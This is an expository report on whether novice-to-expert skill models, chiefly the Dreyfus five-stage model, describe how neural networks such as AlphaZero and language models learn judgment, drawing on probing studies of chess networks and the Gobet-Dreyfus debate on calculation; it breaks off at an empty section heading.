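# Whether novice-to-expert skill models describe how language models acquire judgment

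## What the stage models claim, and how language models are trained

In a stage model of skill, learners pass through distinct kinds of performance in a fixed order, from novice to expert. Psychologists and philosophers built these models to describe people such as student pilots, nurses, chess players and schoolchildren doing arithmetic. The best-known model comes from Stuart Dreyfus, who worked in operations research (the mathematical study of decisions), and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley. In their model, a beginner follows explicit rules, while an expert takes in a whole situation and responds without consulting rules.

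Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, also improve with training, and they now do work that requires judgment in people, such as diagnosing an illness. A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Nobody writes its skills into it by hand. People who supervise trainees expect different kinds of mistakes from beginners and experienced workers. Anyone who expects the same pattern from a language model needs to know whether its skills develop in a similar order to a person's.

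### The 1980 model

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) aims to describe how a student's way of seeing a task changes between the first lesson and mastery. The US Air Force funded the work. The Dreyfus brothers worked from descriptions of learning rather than experiments of their own. Their sources were the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies of how beginners and experienced players see a chessboard, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals.

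An instructor first breaks the task into features that anyone can recognize without experience of it, then gives the novice rules for responding to those features. A novice chess player learns what each type of piece is worth and adds up the values. A novice pilot reads the instruments and moves the controls according to the readings.

After seeing enough real chess positions or runway approaches, students start to recognize recurring patterns, which the brothers call aspects. Examples are a weak king's side in chess, or an aircraft that is too high on its approach or close to a stall. An instructor can point to clear examples of an aspect but cannot define it for someone who has never seen one. Students at this second stage, which the 1980 report calls competence, follow guidelines phrased in terms of aspects and give every aspect the same weight.

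At the proficiency stage, the weights differ because the whole situation now has meaning in relation to a long-term goal. In chess, an unbalanced pawn structure can be crucial to one strategic plan and irrelevant to another. A pilot intent on landing ignores the terrain beyond the far end of the runway, but that terrain matters a great deal if the approach goes wrong and the pilot considers going around for another try. The proficient performer still needs a memorized principle to choose an action.

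Experts no longer need the principle. They have met so many situations that each type brings a response to mind, as when a chess player looks at the board and a good move occurs to them. Pilots at this stage report feeling that they are flying, rather than that they are flying an aircraft. They fly worse if they suddenly reflect on what they are doing. The fifth stage, mastery, consists of moments when an expert stops monitoring the performance and becomes wholly absorbed in it. It adds no further mental capacity.

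Dreyfus and Dreyfus derive the five stages from four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form. A novice has all four in the primitive form, and each later stage converts one more, for good:

| Function | Primitive form | Sophisticated form | Stage that brings the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Competent |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Holistic | Proficient |
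| Decision | Analytical | Intuitive | Expert |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Absorbed | Master |

Recollection is what the performer draws from memory, either context-free facts or situations like the current one. In recognition, the performer sees either separate parts or the whole. The performer makes a decision either by working it out or by knowing what to do as soon as they recognize the situation. Awareness concerns whether the performer stands back to check what they are doing.

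Most of the theory is in the order of the rows. Four functions with two forms each give sixteen possible combinations, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus allow only five, because on their account each function can reach its sophisticated form only after all the functions above it have done so. For instance, nobody should be able to decide intuitively while still seeing the situation as separate parts. A learner with one of the other eleven combinations would be evidence against the model.

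The evidence for that ordering is weaker than the table suggests. It consists of what performers noticed about themselves, organized by two authors with a theory. The report's firmest numbers are decent evidence for a narrower claim, that familiar, concrete material helps people reason. In a 1972 experiment, twenty-four people had to pick out which envelopes to turn over to check whether someone had broken a postal rule about stamps on sealed letters, and twenty-two chose correctly. When the same people were given the same logical problem in arbitrary symbols, seven did. The brothers use this result against the view, which they associate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, that proficiency grows by moving from the concrete to the abstract. But the experiment did not follow anyone's learning over time, so it cannot show that people pass through five stages or in what order.

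Stuart Dreyfus later restated the model in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) and, with the Berkeley philosopher B. Scot Rousse, in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021). Both papers use the stages novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert, and the definitions have changed along with the names. The person who recognizes aspects, called "competent" in 1980, is now the advanced beginner. The competent performer now deliberately chooses a plan, which settles what matters and what to ignore, and feels responsible when the plan fails. Absorption has become a passing state that experts sometimes enter, and mastery has become a sixth stage for the few who push past what normally works. The rest of this report uses the stage names with these later meanings.

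### Learning from an instructor, and learning like a baby

The 1980 report by Dreyfus and Dreyfus models only skills learned through instruction, as the word "directed" in its title indicates. They open by saying that a person can pick up a new skill as a baby does, by "imitation and floundering trial-and-error", or can find an instructor or a manual. They call instruction far more efficient, and essential for something as dangerous as flying.

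Imitation and trial and error fairly describe the two main ways networks learn, so a language model's learning is closer to the kind the brothers set aside. A network that never went through a rule-following stage would not refute the 1980 report, which does not claim that undirected learners start with rules. But we could still learn from it whether the later stages depend on the first one or whether a learner can reach them another way.

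Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus had already partly accepted the second answer. They apply the model to skills that people mostly learn without lessons, such as walking down a crowded pavement. They allow that some musicians tinker and mimic first and learn formal rules later, entering the sequence as advanced beginners. They also write that performers move back and forth between stages, though they insist that a novice cannot jump straight to competence. And they count animals as experts in the skills their survival demands. A predator, for example, will switch from chasing its prey to cutting off an escape route without deliberating, and it was never given a rule for doing so.

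They also point out that human novices can use instructed rules because they already know so much before their first lesson. A novice driver learns a rule for following distance but isn't given a rule saying that what appears in the mirror is behind the car, which the driver already knows from everyday life. A language model starts with random weights, which makes networks a harder case than either musicians or predators.

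### Three other accounts of practice

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981), John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, built on a three-stage scheme by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which textbooks now usually credit to Fitts and Michael Posner together. In the cognitive stage, learners talk themselves through the task; in the associative stage, they remove errors and talk less; in the autonomous stage, they keep getting faster, often indefinitely. To explain these stages, Anderson wrote a computer model in which skilled behaviour comes from if-then rules called productions. Learners first store instructions as facts, which they must keep in mind while general-purpose procedures slowly interpret them. Practice merges steps that regularly follow one another into a single step, with the facts built in. For example, two rules for dialing a telephone number digit by digit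 become one rule that dials Mary's number. Anderson's evidence includes a geometry student who first needed to reread a postulate about congruent triangles (a statement the textbook assumes without proof) phrase by phrase, with long pauses, but a few problems later named it "right off the top of my head". In Anderson's account, experts still use rules but may no longer be able to recite them. He later changed his view of how learning starts. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe learners who first copy the solutions of worked examples and then develop general rules with practice.

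Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, attributed skill to stored memories rather than compiled rules. He proposed that a beginner starts with a slow general method, and that each use of it leaves a separate memory of the problem and its answer. Children first add by counting, for example, and later remember that 4 and 3 make 7. The method and all the stored memories race, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. More memories make it likelier that one of them is quick, so response time falls along the curve RT = a + bN^(−c), where N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time possible, b is the amount by which practice can reduce the time, and c is the rate of learning. In Logan's simulations, the original method still finished first about one time in five after sixteen encounters with an item. He predicted that the spread of response times would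 shrink with the same exponent c as the average, and experiments on recognizing words and on arithmetic with letters supported this prediction. Practised people also did poorly on items they had not seen, as expected if they had learned specific answers. On this theory, practice adds memories without changing the underlying mechanism, and the learner eventually answers mostly from memory instead of using the general method.

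Psychologists had meanwhile been arguing about whether expert intuition is reliable. Daniel Kahneman had demonstrated errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made sound decisions without comparing options. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them. Fire commanders and intensive-care nurses have both, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands to predict who would develop typhoid, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them. Kahneman and Klein also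 warn that the same professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one, and that a person's confidence is a poor guide to which is which. Their paper describes no stages, but it gives a reason to ask what any fast and fluent performer learned from and who corrected it.

The Dreyfus brothers say an expert ends up with a repertoire of whole situations, Anderson says a set of compiled rules, and Logan says a store of remembered cases. An expert who answers at once and cannot say how would fit any of these accounts, so performers' own reports, on which the Dreyfus brothers' 1980 model relies heavily, cannot show which is right. Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network, although this does not by itself show what the weights do.

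### Judgment, intuition and two kinds of rule

The 1980 table ends in intuition, but this report is about judgment. Rousse and Scapini, who defend the Dreyfus model, distinguish the two in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026). They describe intuition as knowing one's way around, so that a typical situation makes sense at once and the performer sees what to do. Judgment, in their account, is reflective. It involves considering the particular case and not only the pattern it fits, understanding why things are going well or badly, and noticing when a situation calls for breaching the usual standards. Intuition is enough for routine work, but people need judgment when something is new, when the stakes are high, or when they have to evaluate someone else's work.

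Two working definitions follow from this. Intuition is a fast response to a situation, shaped by experience, without step-by-step reasoning. Judgment is seeing what a particular case calls for, including when to set a rule aside, and being able to assess why. Rousse and Scapini also care that a person with judgment is committed to the outcome and answers for it, and they think people should not hand that part over to machines. This definition of judgment leaves that part out because performance tests can show whether a system tells an exception from a routine case, but can hardly show whether anything is at stake for it. For the same reason, it leaves out the emotional involvement that Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus consider necessary to reach proficiency.

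The fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949 shows the difference between the two. Rousse and Dreyfus retell how Wagner Dodge, foreman of a firefighting crew, first did the normal thing and led his men uphill, away from the flames. As the fire gained on them in tall grass, he told them to drop their tools, set fire to the grass in front of them and ordered everyone to lie down in the burnt patch. The crew thought he had lost his mind. Thirteen of them died, and Dodge survived in the ashes. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that an uneasy sense of the grass led Dodge to see the whole situation afresh. They call this "perspectival deliberation", in which an expert tests and improves on a first intuition. Their account of Dodge's thinking is a reconstruction, but it shows that defenders of the model want experts to reflect as well as act quickly. None of the four functions in the 1980 table includes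 this kind of reflection, so a performer could meet the table's description of an expert and still lack judgment in the sense defined here.

"Rule" also has two meanings that need separating. An instructed rule is one stated in words that a learner is told to apply, as when a pupil hears "add an s to the noun" and obeys. A learned regularity is a general pattern that a network's weights come to compute without anyone having told it the pattern, as when a network that has read many English plurals adds an s to a newly invented noun. Children have learned regularities too. Kahneman and Klein point out that a small child uses good cues to tell dogs from cats but cannot say what the cues are. The stage models put instructed rules at the start, so finding that a network picked up a general pattern early in training would not show that it began as a Dreyfus novice.

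### Five claims to test

The stage models make five claims that one can hold against a trained network.

1. Rules come first. This means instructed rules, and the 1980 report limits the claim to learners who have an instructor. Anderson agreed in 1981 and had moved to examples first by 1997. Logan's beginners start from a general method, which may or may not have come to them in words.

2. The order is fixed. The 1980 table gives the strict version, with five permitted profiles out of sixteen. The 2021 restatement is looser, since it lets experts fall back on rules in unfamiliar situations and lets some beginners skip the first stage. Only the strict version is easy to refute.

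3. Changes are of kind and not only of amount. An expert does something different from a novice and does not merely do the same thing faster. Logan's theory is a warning about how to test this, because in it a smooth curve of improvement conceals a switch from calculating to remembering. A smooth curve does not rule out a change of kind, and by the same token a jump in test scores does not establish one.

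4. Deliberation gives way to intuition. Rousse and Dreyfus stress a condition that they say critics overlook: experts stop deciding "when things are proceeding normally". Even so, the psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that the model badly underrates how much experts calculate.

5. Experts cannot state the rules behind what they do. On the Dreyfus view this is because no rules are at work any longer; on Anderson's, because the rules have changed form. Either way the inability may be partial. Some nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe could tell that a newborn had an infection before the blood tests did, and at first had no idea how. Interviewers who took them back through particular cases drew out a list of cues, some of them new to the medical literature, and used the findings to train other nurses.

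The claims are separate, so a network might satisfy the fourth but not the first. None of the five is directly about judgment, so even if a network satisfied them all, it could remain unclear whether the stage models describe how language models acquire judgment.

### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and longest phase. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions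 of tokens. The text may include grammar books and chess manuals, so the model is trained on written rules, but only as more text to predict, and nothing in pretraining requires it to apply them.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Developers can introduce instructed rules during post-training by writing down principles and training the model to follow them. Users can also introduce rules after training by typing instructions.

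During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers can give the same test to checkpoints from the first and last days. The test doesn't change the model, whereas a child may learn from being tested. But checkpoints are saved at intervals, so an ability that grew steadily between two of them will look as if it appeared all at once.

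## AlphaZero learning chess from self-play

Chess is one of the skills that the Dreyfus brothers follow from novice to expert, and their novice begins by learning what each piece is worth. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became a superhuman chess player without anyone teaching it the value of the pieces. AlphaZero started with random weights and learned only from self-play. In nine hours of training it played 44 million games against itself, and it then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Researchers later repeated the training and saved checkpoints to see what the network learned first.

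The developers say they gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, an input laid out like the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game. The version of Stockfish it played evaluated positions by adding up weighted features that people had written by hand, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. Of the two programs, Stockfish was closer to the Dreyfus novice.

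### The training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that examines possible future moves and replies before choosing a move. Given a position s, the network returns a vector **p**, which contains a probability for each legal move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Training repeats four steps.

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of possible moves from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that few simulations have tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update its estimate of every move along the line.
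2. The program counts how many simulations began with each move. Those counts, as shares of the total, form a second set of probabilities, **π**, and the program draws its actual move from them.
3. When the game ends, the rules give its result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring **p** closer to **π** and v closer to z. The adjusted network then guides the search in later games.

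The loss that training reduces has one term for each aim and a third that restrains the weights:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

None of the formula's three terms refers to material, king safety or human play. The first penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network put v at 0.5 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25. The second sums over all moves a and penalizes the network for giving little probability to moves that received many of the search's simulations. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 and the search spent 600 of its 800 simulations on it, π is 0.75 and the move adds 1.73 to the loss. It would add only 0.22 if the network had also given it 0.75. This term has the same form as the loss in language-model pretraining, except that the target comes from a search and not from the next token of a text. The third term penalizes large weights,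 where θ stands for all the network's weights and c is a small constant.

The network starts with random weights, so its first evaluations are worthless. The only reliable information at that point comes from the results of finished games and from simulations that reach the end of a game.

### Slow search as the teacher of fast judgment

The network responds to a position in a single pass, while the search calculates possible continuations more slowly. Training uses the search's results to improve the network's fast response, so how much the network gains depends on how far the two differ. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's initial choice of move produce many positions but little to learn from.

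The general method is called expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. DeepMind independently developed the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. Anthony and his co-authors call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They first trained an apprentice to imitate a plain search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Without using any search itself, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then let the apprentice guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. As the cycle continued, later apprentices outplayed earlier experts.

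The three researchers took the idea from the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic mode of thought and a slow, deliberate one, and that studying positions in depth improves a player's intuition. Their results support half of the stage models' fourth claim, that deliberation can build intuition. But intuition doesn't replace deliberation here, since AlphaZero still searches when it plays, and its match results come from the network and search together. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better training targets. Logan's theory doesn't quite fit either, because practised people in his account relied on remembered answers, whereas the apprentice network has to apply what the search found to new positions.

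In another study of Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) observed the transfer from search to network during training. They tested 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style agent on patterns that Hex players teach to newcomers. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that the player can join in two ways, so an opponent who blocks one leaves the other open. The team built boards on which the agent would win only if it used the pattern. The search began to pass these tests before the network did on its own, and both did so before the team could reliably read the patterns from the network's internal activity. The team notes that the network could have passed first, since it also learns from the results of games. The timing doesn't prove that the search's use of a pattern caused the network to encode it, but that is how the training loop should work.

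### How to look for a concept inside the network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of what AlphaZero learned and when. The team, which included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained the program for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions, and saved a checkpoint every thousand steps. Each of the network's 20 layers passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next. The team wanted to know whether these activations encoded concepts that chess players use, such as whether a queen is open to capture. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish's code and programmed 116 more.

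For each concept, layer and checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple predictor that receives the activations and has to estimate the concept's value. It can only multiply activations by weights and add up the results (for yes-or-no concepts it turns the sum into a probability), and a penalty pushes most of its weights to zero. This keeps the probe from working out the concept by itself. The team trained the probes on positions from human games and scored them on 30,000 others, using

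r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a position, g the probe's estimate and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0. Stockfish's overall verdict on a position, for instance, was barely readable early in training. By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onward scored above 0.75. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network served as baselines, so the rise must come from training.

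A high score means that the network contains the information in a form simple enough for the probe to extract. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. A low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because the network may spread it over too many activations or encode it in a form the probe cannot read. Probes also find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. This is one reason later researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts and taught them to grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

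Probes help little in showing when AlphaZero learned material, the total value of a player's pieces, because each side's total is easy to read from the raw board before any training. The evidence that it learned material first comes from McGrath and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the network's own evaluation v from six Stockfish concepts: material, imbalance (which compares the two sides' mix of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. They gave each concept a weight, added up the results and squeezed the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Each weight shows how closely the network's evaluation follows that concept at a given checkpoint.

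### What came first

The team reran this analysis over three training runs for the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022). Taken together, the two versions give this timetable:

| Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network's evaluation came to follow material closely |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopted standard opening moves |
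| 32,000 onward | King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approached the textbook ones |

The openings changed fastest. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over the possible first moves. Within about 10,000 more steps, or 1% of the training, it settled on advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4) as a good move. In the same period, the total probability it gave to Black's four most common replies rose from 20% to 80%. Many of the probes also improved sharply at around 32,000 steps. The exact step numbers aren't very important, since the authors say that the onset would shift if they updated the self-play network more or less often.

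A second training run produced much the same pattern of probe scores, and material emerges early in both versions of the paper. The order of the minor concepts is less reliable. Space, which measures the safe squares a player controls near the centre, emerged late in the 2021 analysis but was among the first two concepts to have a detectable weight in the 2022 analysis, at 2,000 steps.

Kramnik found a similar order by studying games between checkpoints before he saw the measurements. In his judgment, the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges to the version at 32,000. The 64,000-step version was better at judging king safety, and by 128,000 steps the program could tell much more reliably which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a piece that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra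 material.

He also suspected that tactical skill, which wins through short forcing sequences, came before positional skill, which pays off many moves later. To check, the team had the checkpoints play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the program gained 365 Elo rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences are small, and the team calls them circumstantial evidence. Their explanation is that an early network spreads its probability over so many moves that the search cannot look far ahead. Once the network gives bad moves little probability, the same number of simulations reaches deeper, to where a positional advantage starts to matter. If that is right, the order in which the skills developed depends partly on how deep the search could go at each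 stage.

### Human players, past and present

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero frequently played each of the twelve most common human openings at some point in training. But McGrath's team found that its first moves became less varied as it trained, while human first moves have become more varied over the centuries. They measured variety in bits of entropy, which is 0 if every game starts the same way and 4.32 if all twenty legal first moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's variety fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86. In recorded human games, variety rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century.

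This contrast is hard to interpret, partly because the early human record consists of only 135 games. McGrath and colleagues also point out that the historical data reflect the collective knowledge of relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. The stage models describe how one person learns, so five centuries of published games are a poor test of them.

The paper concludes from comparing training runs that "there are multiple paths to chess mastery". AlphaZero learned broad concepts in a similar order each time, but its particular habits depended on the run. In the Ruy Lopez, a much-studied old opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. One of them, the Berlin defence, was less well regarded until Kramnik championed it. Of four AlphaZero runs, two ended with about 90% of their probability on the Berlin, and two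 strongly favoured the other reply.

The contrast with human learners is sharper in Go, where two programs learned a skill late, or incompletely, that human beginners acquire early. About three hours into its training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as most human beginners do, according to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Human novices soon learn to continue the pattern in their heads and see who will win the chase. ELF OpenGo, a similar program, was tested on 100 ladder positions and still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as many simulations, according to a passage from its paper quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*.

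### Was AlphaZero a novice counting pieces?

McGrath and colleagues remark that learning material first is consistent with how people start. But AlphaZero learned piece values from self-play and was never given a rule about them. It therefore differs from a Dreyfus novice, who adds up piece values by following an instructed rule and only later learns to see the whole board.

Material probably came first for a simpler reason. Part of the network's training is to predict who will win, and the side with more pieces usually does. The piece counts are already in the input, so a weighted sum of them gives a decent forecast with very little computation. King safety takes more computation and helps only a player who can carry out an attack or defend against one. Earlier work also supports this explanation. Silver and colleagues mention a chess program by Don Beal and Martin Smith that started with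 random piece values and learned better ones through self-play alone. The explanation is untested, but one could test it by training on a chess variant in which extra pieces help little and seeing whether another concept comes first.

AlphaZero also learned piece values in the opposite order from a human novice. Beginners learn on the first day that a knight is worth three pawns and a queen nine, long before they know when to ignore those numbers. AlphaZero's relative values came close to the textbook ones only after 128,000 steps, when it already played standard openings and took account of king safety in its evaluation.

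In some ways, the early network looks more like a combination that the 1980 table rules out. It picked moves in a single pass, which resembles intuitive decision, but its evaluation followed little more than a count of separate pieces, which resembles decomposed recognition. This hardly refutes Dreyfus and Dreyfus, because they were writing about people with instructors, and a weight in a statistical fit only loosely resembles a way of seeing. But it shows that learning topics in order is different from passing through stages. McGrath's team found that material came before king safety, but did not find that the network changed how it decided, and it produced its answer in one pass at every checkpoint.

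The best evidence for a qualitative change is that after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the network's later layers. The network may have stopped treating material as a separate sum and started evaluating it in context, as a proficient player would. Alternatively, the later layers may have discarded the information once it was no longer needed, or kept it in a form that a linear probe misses. The study's results do not show which explanation is correct.

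The results from Hex give even less support for a sequence of stages. Lovering and colleagues found no "obvious order or curriculum", with simple and complex patterns developing in parallel. The agent started to improve on the pattern tests before the network's first layer began to reflect which cells were neighbours, whereas an instructor would surely explain the board first. Even at the end of training, the agent filled cells that could no longer affect the result in a quarter of the relevant tests. Hex guides include warnings against such moves, but training did little to discourage them, because a wasted move makes no difference if the agent wins anyway.

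Several later studies of chess networks examine the layers of a trained network rather than how a network changes during training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows how the weight on Stockfish's concepts shifts from layer to layer, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies a network whose level of play varies while its parameters stay fixed. Neither change is learning, so neither can be treated as a sequence of learning stages.

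*ChessArena* (2025) follows a language model through training and describes an order of learning nearly the reverse of AlphaZero's. Its developers used reinforcement learning to improve the chess of a model already trained on a great deal of human text, then compared the reasoning it wrote about the same positions early and late in training. The model at first overestimated threats to the king that had no real force, and showed a marked preference for winning material only later. This evidence is weak because it rests on a few examples of written reasoning, but it fits the view that the order depends on what a learner starts with and what its training rewards.

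None of this shows that AlphaZero has judgment, in the sense of recognizing when a familiar pattern no longer applies. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a different network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level. That network struggles at Chess960, where the pieces move as usual but the back row starts in a shuffled order.

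## Whether fast chess judgment contains calculation

A strong player can glance at a chessboard and name a good move within seconds. The Dreyfus brothers treat this as a clear case of expert intuition. Their critics reply that masters also calculate, working through possible moves and replies, and that this is part of what makes them strong. Neural networks that choose a move in a single pass also raise the question of whether fast judgment contains calculation. Researchers can interfere with a network's computation and see whether the move changes, whereas with people they have to infer the answer from timing, memory tests and what players say while they think.

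### What masters see in five seconds

Rousse and Dreyfus write that a grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move "without noticeable degradation in performance". They cite an estimate that an expert player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position. In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers describe an informal test in which an international master had to add numbers read aloud to him while he played. The master "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker player, and the brothers concluded that expert play can stay fluid when there is no time to analyse problems or make plans.

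The psychologists Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the book gives too little detail to evaluate this test. But they agree that chess intuition is real and collect firmer evidence for it. One grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problem positions within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Performance in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, shares 81% of its variance with ratings from standard chess, at about three minutes a move, so the best slow players are mostly the best fast players too. Slow thinking could still add a lot, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone played worse at speed by a similar amount.

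The leading explanation of this speed comes from research on memory. De Groot, and later the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, briefly showed players a position and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters did so almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon proposed in 1973 that strong players see the board as chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, and that practice links these chunks to likely moves. For example, a certain pawn formation in front of the king might bring a bishop sacrifice to mind. On this theory, experts have the same narrow attention and small short-term memory as novices but recognize far more, and they judge intuitively by recalling answers they first found through slow problem solving.

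Critics pointed out that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to capture a whole position, and that masters store new positions faster than the theory allows. Gobet and Simon responded with template theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. For a particular opening, the core might hold the pieces that always appear and the slots those that vary. In CHREST, a computer model of the theory, creating a new chunk takes about eight seconds but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so a master could take in most of a board in a five-second look. The theory also explains why masters remember randomly arranged pieces slightly better than weaker players do, since small familiar groups turn up by chance even on a random board. This is hard to reconcile with the Dreyfus view that experts store each position as an unanalysable whole.

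Recognition alone does not produce strong play, at least in these models. Gobet and a colleague built CHUMP, a program that linked chunks to moves from master games and never looked ahead. It played weakly, although it did better in positions that called for long-term judgment than in those where short tactical sequences mattered. People also play worse when they cannot calculate. Gobet and Chassy cite a controlled experiment in which players chose substantially worse moves in tactical positions while doing a second task that occupied working memory. Other studies found that players do worse with less time to think, though grandmasters remain fairly strong. In Gobet's account, recognition and search alternate. The player recognizes a chunk that brings a move to mind, imagines the resulting position, and uses the chunks in that position to decide what to examine next.

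### The 2018 dispute

Gobet (2018), in *The Future of Expertise*, accused the Dreyfus brothers of claiming that experts neither search nor think analytically, and of ignoring the evidence de Groot began collecting in the 1940s. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this "a complete caricature". They replied that the brothers had limited their claim to situations where things are proceeding normally, and quoted a passage from *Mind over Machine* in which a master "puts calculation in the service of intuition" by following a sequence of moves and then judging the resulting position intuitively.

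Dreyfus and Rousse added that Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot's work in a 1982 paper. In it, he argued that chess is unusual because a player can imagine a future position completely, so it means as much to them as the present one. He concluded that skilled people in other fields need not look ahead in the same way. He also argued that calculation cannot be crucial even in chess, since strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

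Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, considered normal and abnormal situations separately. For normal ones, he quoted Stuart Dreyfus's 2004 statement that an expert "does not even think". He countered it with de Groot's records of players thinking aloud, all of which contain evidence of search. At least one of de Groot's positions was ordinary enough to remind several players of known positions or openings. For abnormal situations, Gobet found that *Mind over Machine* contradicts itself. It says both that experts deliberate without calculating and that they calculate, but not when each applies.

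The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Dreyfus and Rousse accept that chess experts search, and Gobet and Chassy write that they object to the neglect of look-ahead, not to the importance of intuition. In 2021, Rousse and Dreyfus partly answered Gobet's second complaint by listing occasions for deliberation. An expert may face a situation too new to suggest any response, or may have to choose between two intuitive readings. In the second case, the expert may think ahead to the positions each reading would lead to.

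They still disagree about how much calculation contributes in an ordinary position. De Groot's records support Gobet's view, although asking players to think aloud may encourage them to deliberate. The 2021 version is harder to test, because its defenders can say that any expert who calculates must have met something unusual. The dispute is mostly about calculation that players are aware of. A fast response might also depend on look-ahead that the player could not report, and none of these experiments could detect it.

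### Strong play without search

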